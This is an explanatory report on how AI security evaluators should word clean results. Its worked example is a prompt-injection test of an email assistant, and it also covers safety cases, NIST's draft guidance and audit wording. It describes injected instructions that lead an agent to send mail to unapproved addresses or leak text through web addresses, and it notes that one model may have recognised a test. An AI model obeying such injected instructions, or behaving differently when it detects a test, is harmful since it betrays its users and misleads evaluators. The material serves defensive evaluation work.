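Reports like these are strong evidence that a problem exists, but their absence is weak evidence of security, because someone has to look for a flaw, find it, recognise it and report it. If a serious flaw has a 20% chance of being discovered by an honest researcher within a year, and a 50% chance of being reported if discovered, there is a 90% chance that the year passes with no report even though the flaw exists. Someone who initially thought the product had a 50% chance of containing such a flaw should lower that estimate only to about 47% after a year without a report. Criminals who find a flaw have good reason not to report it, and monitoring misses whatever its detector cannot recognise.

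Warnings may also reach customers without being made public. When heise online asked how customers learn about affected products, a BSI spokesperson said that the certified chips are part of complex supply chains and that manufacturers inform their own customers. A search for public warnings about a product could therefore find nothing even if the manufacturer had warned its buyers.

Evidence found after release may come too late for some devices. Roche informed Yubico of the flaw on 19 April 2024, and a month later the company released keys with its own cryptographic library, which does not have it. But Yubico deliberately prevents updates to the software on its keys, so the older ones remain vulnerable for as long as people use them.

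### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. For an agent that handles customer records, the main claim might be that no outsider can make it send those records out of the company. The supporting claims could be that the agent can email only approved addresses, that the code enforcing this limit works, that nobody can change the address list without permission, and that staff would notice a breach quickly. A proof might support one of these claims, while tests, an inspection of the company's procedures and a monitoring exercise might support the others.

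This structure can direct tests to where they are most useful. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the assumptions around the verified protocol code rather than for the code itself, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Similarly, a developer who relies on CaMeL would learn more from attacks on its interpreter and policies than from thousands more emails that ask the agent to take a step outside its plan.

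*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that developers and people from outside the company search systematically for "defeaters", reasons a safety case's argument might be wrong even if all its evidence is accurate. An outsider may question an assumption that the whole development team shares, just as a different test method may find a flaw that repeated tests have missed.

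Shared assumptions can make a safety case look far stronger than it is. Suppose that an agent is insecure, and that a test, a monitoring system and a review of past incidents each have a 10% chance of looking clean anyway. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them look clean is 0.1%. Now suppose that all three use the same classifier to recognise a breach, and there is a 5% chance that it cannot recognise this kind. If it can't, all three will look clean. The chance that all three look clean is then about 5%, or 50 times as high, even if each still has a 10% chance overall. The safety case should state the assumption that the classifier works as a separate claim, with its own evidence, and count the doubt about it once.

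If the case depends on five claims that must all be true, and each has at most a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, whether or not they share assumptions. Adding these chances is therefore always safe, though the result may be too pessimistic. By contrast, multiplying the chances that several pieces of evidence are wrong is safe only when there is good reason to think that they fail independently.

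Credible values for these probabilities are very hard to obtain, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* acknowledges, and there is no standard method that AI developers must use. The 5% for a faulty classifier might be a guess. But if it is written down, a reviewer can see which assumption to check first and how much the whole case would weaken if the guess were too low.

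## How should an evaluator word the conclusion?

Many people who rely on an evaluation read its conclusion and never see the logs, so the conclusion itself has to include the limits of a clean result. It should give:

- the system and its version
- the configuration, including tools, permissions and safeguards
- the threat model
- the attacks and the effort behind them, such as attempts, time, money and whether the attackers could adapt
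- the number of independent trials
- the detector and its recall
- the upper confidence bound on the failure rate
- what the evaluators left out
- the date of the test
- the changes that call for a new test

The changes should be events that the system's owner will notice, such as a new model version, a new permission or the publication of a new kind of attack. "Any material change" is too vague, because the person who changes a setting may not know that the result depended on it.

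### One result, five wordings

Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads and sends a user's email. Evaluators send it 520 emails with injected instructions, and their detector flags no successful attacks. They could word the result in at least five ways.

The test does not support the conclusion that "the system is secure." That conclusion covers stolen passwords, flaws in the mail server and attacks not yet invented, and the evaluators tested none of those.

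The conclusion "The system passed our prompt-injection test" at least limits the claim to one kind of attack and makes clear that it rests on a test. But readers don't know what standard the system had to meet to pass. If the pass rule allowed a 1% attack success rate, a system with five recorded attack successes in 520 trials would also have passed.

"We recorded no successful attacks in 520 prompt-injection trials" is a true statement that anyone with the logs can check. The word "recorded" allows for the possibility that the detector missed some successful attacks, though few readers will notice. Many will take 0 out of 520 to mean that the failure rate is zero. Readers also can't tell whether the evaluators tried 520 different attacks or one attack 520 times.

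The statement "With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.57% of prompt-injection attacks succeed against the system" gives the correct upper bound for 520 clean trials and avoids implying that the rate is zero. It is otherwise worse than the plain count, because it assumes that the detector caught every successful attack and applies a result about the attacks tested to all prompt-injection attacks. The decimal places also make the claim look more careful than it is.

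A fully bounded statement might read:

> From 2 to 6 November 2026, we tested version 2.3 of the assistant with its default instructions, its input filter on, and permission to read and send mail without approval. The attacker could email the user but could not see the assistant's replies. We drew 520 attacks at random from a library of 8,000 published prompt injections and ran each once, in a fresh session. We confirmed from the logs that the assistant opened every email. Our detector, which looks for mail sent to addresses the user has not approved, flagged no successful attacks. To check the detector, we produced 60 successful attacks by switching the filter off and mixed them into the logs. It caught all 60. With at least 95% confidence, no more than 0.75% of the attacks in this library would succeed in this configuration. We did not test attachments, attacks spread over several emails,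 attackers who adapt to the defence, or the calendar connection, which was out of service. A new test is needed after any change to the model version, instructions, filter, tools or permissions, or after a new family of attacks is published.

The bound has risen from 0.57% to 0.75% because it now allows for attacks that the detector missed. At 97.5% confidence, zero flags in 520 trials give an upper bound of 0.707% on the rate of flagged successes. The detector caught all 60 known failures, which gives a lower bound of 94.0% on its recall at the same confidence. Dividing 0.707% by 0.940 gives 0.75%, and the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%.

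Because the evaluators drew the attacks at random, the bound holds for the whole library, even if many of its 8,000 attacks are variants of one another. If they had instead written 20 templates and generated 26 variants of each, they would have had to correct for related prompts, and it would have been much less clear which attacks the bound described.

Even with this wording, a reader might take 0.75% as the chance of a break-in. A real attacker could write an attack that isn't in the library or reuse one that works, and the developer may have trained the assistant on the same published attacks. The evaluator therefore has to mention adaptive attackers in the statement.

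At about 200 words, it is also too long for a headline. A fair short version would be: "We recorded no successful attack in 520 single-email trials. Up to 0.75% of the attacks we sampled from could still succeed, and we did not test attackers who adapt." If there is room for only one exclusion, it should be the one most likely to change the reader's decision.

### Not found, not tested, could not be tested, ruled out

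"No issues identified" can describe very different situations. Imagine a report with that phrase beside each of ten types of attack. The evaluators may have tried six of them, skipped three to save time, and failed to get the last one running. More exact wording would separate these cases:

| Wording | What it means | Example from the email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not found | The evaluators looked, with a method that could have found the failure, and recorded none. | Mail sent to an unapproved address after a single injected email |
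| Not tested | The evaluators could have looked but did not. | Instructions hidden in attachments |
| Could not be tested | The evaluators had no workable way to look. | The calendar connection, which was out of service |
| Ruled out under stated assumptions | An argument or a complete check excludes the failure if the assumptions are true. | Sending mail with read-only access, if the mail server enforces that limit |

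Saying that evaluators "did not test" something suggests a different next step from saying that they "could not test" it. A buyer who cares about something the evaluators did not test can pay for more testing, but more money may not help if they could not test it. For failures that are probably too rare for any feasible benchmark to detect, Kaur recommends stating that clean results cannot certify the system and naming the other evidence the developer relies on.

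Evaluators should also say why they could not test something. A broken connection is an inconvenience, but a vendor's refusal to hand over logs may be a reason not to buy the product.

"Ruled out" is the strongest of the four wordings and needs the most care. The read-only assistant cannot send mail through the mail server, but if it can open web pages, it might leak a message by putting the text in a web address. The evaluators have ruled out only sending mail, but a reader could easily assume they have ruled out leaks too.

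### What NIST's draft recommends

The most relevant official guidance is a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

Three of its practices concern analysis and reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes them:

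- Practice 3.1 is about uncertainty. The draft distinguishes variation between repeated runs of the same test items from variation that would come from drawing different items. It warns that the statistics may leave out other influences, such as the format of the prompts or conditions in the test environment.
- Practice 3.2 is about sharing details. Evaluators should consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and the draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.
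- Practice 3.3 asks evaluators to report qualified claims.

In the draft for the email assistant, one kind of variation concerns whether an attack that failed once would fail again, and the other concerns whether other attacks from the library would have failed too. The 0.75% bound covers both because each trial combined a fresh random attack with a fresh run. If the evaluators had repeated ten attacks 52 times each, they would have a good idea of whether those ten work but would know almost nothing about the rest of the library.

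The Princeton researchers support qualified claims and want the final version to go further. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent, given the same task under the same conditions, often produced different outcomes, so they argue that a single run should not count as proof that an agent is reliable. They also want claims to specify whether a person will check the agent's work, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. Human review matters for security too, because a successful injection may produce only a suspicious draft if the user approves every outgoing email.

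NIST does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the initial draft. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre that wrote the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the centre released a draft in a different series, SP 2400-801, on the help that AI gives its users. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until 22 February.

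The International Network's guide advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim, and to acknowledge what they exclude. It also recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. However, it does not cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results, so it gives little direct help with wording a clean security result.

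### Kaur's template for clean results

Kaur proposes a much more detailed form, with 22 fields, which evaluators would complete for each model and each category of harm. It asks for:

- the threat model, the procedure for provoking failures, and whether a trial means a prompt or a whole campaign
- the exact number of trials, failures and responses per prompt
- the correlation between related prompts, and an upper bound with and without a correction for it
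- how often the procedure succeeds against a positive control, and how often it would succeed against an acceptable system
- the smallest difference the evaluators set out to detect, which they must choose before the test
- how well the result holds for reworded prompts and unfamiliar families of attack
- the strongest claim that the result supports

The success rate against an acceptable system and the correlation between related prompts are both hard to estimate. Kaur argues that completing the form mostly means reporting data that laboratories already have, which is too optimistic for these two quantities.

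The template also has no fields for tools and permissions, the date, the changes that call for a new test, or the detector's recall. Evaluators of an agent would need to add all of these, although the success rate against a positive control partly reflects recall, because a detector that misses failures will miss some of them there too.

Current practice falls well short of the template. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one measured outcome with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a binary harm rate. This is presumably the 4 in 328 prompts reported in Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which is among the nine. None of the disclosures gave the information about related trials that a reader would need to interpret such a rate.

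### Three short conclusions from 2026

Clean results from 2026 show how much a short conclusion can omit even when the paper behind it is careful.

*Propensity Inference* lists "0%" for unsanctioned actions by Claude Opus 4.5 in two test environments. The entry identifies the model, the environment and the behaviour, but it lacks an upper bound. Because the table rounds its percentages, "0%" could also stand for a small nonzero rate. A count such as "0/503" would show whether the result was clean and take no more space.

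Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on an output filter. The paper describes the model, the defence and the attacker, but readers also need to know that the attacks made up only three adaptive campaigns and that the detector mainly looked for exact copies of the secret. A short, accurate conclusion would be "No exact copy leaked in three campaigns of 5,000 attacks each."

Opus 5.5 scored 0% for delivering malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's 100 simulated hacking challenges. If each challenge counts as a single trial, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3%. The investigators qualified the result by noting that the model may have recognised the test. A good exclusion names a particular reason why the result might not hold in real use, as this one does.

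The evaluator should also state who did the testing. CAISI, for example, assessed the security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using both its own evaluations and results that Z.ai had reported. When a report combines the two, the evaluator should attribute each finding to its source.

### How auditors and certifiers word their conclusions

Accountants have long had to report that they looked and found nothing wrong. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* sets international rules for checking information other than past financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report. It allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does extensive work and gives a positive opinion, for example that the information is free of material misstatement. For limited assurance, the practitioner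 does less work and concludes that, based on that work, nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement.

The wording of a limited assurance conclusion, that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention, suits a clean security result because it ties the conclusion to the work done. Someone who did no work could truthfully say the same, so the practitioner must also summarise the procedures and explain that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The work must still be enough to give a meaningful level of assurance.

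The comparison has limits. A sustainability report is a fixed document about the past, whereas a system that passes an evaluation can later fail when somebody invents a new attack technique. Limited assurance also normally comes without a number, but a clean run of random trials supports an upper bound on the attack's success rate. A security evaluator can combine the wording of limited assurance with that bound: "Nothing in these 520 trials indicated a successful attack, and the results are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.75%."

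The standard wording on a Common Criteria certificate limits the certificate to a specific version of the product in its evaluated configuration. It refers the reader to the full certification report and disclaims any endorsement or warranty of the product. These limits are appropriate, but a buyer who reads only the certificate won't learn which attacks the laboratory tried or which assumptions it accepted.

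### Should evaluators give a pass mark?

Buyers have good reason to want a simple verdict, because they must decide whether to deploy a system, and a page of qualifications does not settle that decision. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a plan by CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, to test AI tools before agencies use them. The two organizations also intend to produce "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies. An official who has to approve dozens of tools can use a checklist much more easily than 22 statistical fields.

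The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) also argues that a credential needs a defined threshold for passing and failing. Without a common threshold, each vendor can describe its own result as a success. The group, which advocates independent credentials for AI agents, points out that insurers already use evaluation data to price coverage, and that many people who rely on results may not understand confidence intervals. It also criticises the NIST draft for treating evaluation as a single event, with no guidance on when to test again.

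Evaluators have good reasons not to issue a pass mark. It may stay on a product's website long after the underlying model has changed. It doesn't show whether no attacks succeeded or five did, and it gives developers a reason to tune their systems to the test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST cautioned against overinterpreting early results from its own AI testing programme because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks.

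Separating the findings from the decision addresses most of these concerns. The evaluators report what they found and how widely it applies. Someone responsible for the consequences then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and signs that decision. US federal agencies have long done this for ordinary computer systems. An assessor reports the findings, and a senior official decides whether to authorise the system.

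The same finding can justify different decisions. Suppose a charity and a law firm both want the email assistant in the configuration the evaluators tested, and both have decided in advance to accept an expected loss of up to $1,000 a year. The charity expects 10 attacks a year like those in the library and would lose $500 from each one that succeeded. At the upper bound of 0.75%, its expected loss is $37.50 a year. The firm expects 1,000 such attacks a year and would lose $50,000 from each one that succeeded, so its expected loss could be as high as $375,000 a year.

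A single pass mark from the evaluators would have been wrong for either the charity or the firm. The charity can reasonably accept the risk. The firm should reject the assistant, require a person to approve outgoing mail, or pay for enough trials to lower the bound. The firm also has more worth stealing, so it has more reason to worry about adaptive attackers, whom the bound does not cover.

The charity can still give its staff a simple verdict: "Approved for general correspondence until 30 June 2027, version 2.3 only." This is a pass mark, but it has a scope and an expiry date, and the charity issues it as the organisation that accepts the risk.

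Small buyers may not know how to choose a threshold, so regulators or industry bodies could set thresholds for common uses, as aviation does. The Princeton researchers note that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. For this reason, Kaur recommends publicly registering decision criteria in advance.

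### The opposite mistake

The disclaimer "no test can prove that a system is secure" applies both to 520 random trials with a checked detector and to ten hand-picked prompts. If evaluators who are afraid of claiming too much say nothing more, buyers have little reason to pay for the better test.

The clean result for the email assistant is substantial evidence. If 2% of the attacks in the library worked and the detector caught every success, a clean run of 520 attacks would happen about once in 36,500 tries. Many agents do far worse than 2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 with no added defence, though those were different attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable. A buyer still has good reason to prefer an assistant with this result to an untested one.

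Kaur draws a parallel with medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators then began to require trials large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make, with the plan registered beforehand. An evaluator can apply the same standard to a disclaimer by replacing "the system may still be insecure" with the specific doubt that matters, such as "we did not test attackers who adapt to the filter". A buyer can then pay someone to investigate that doubt.
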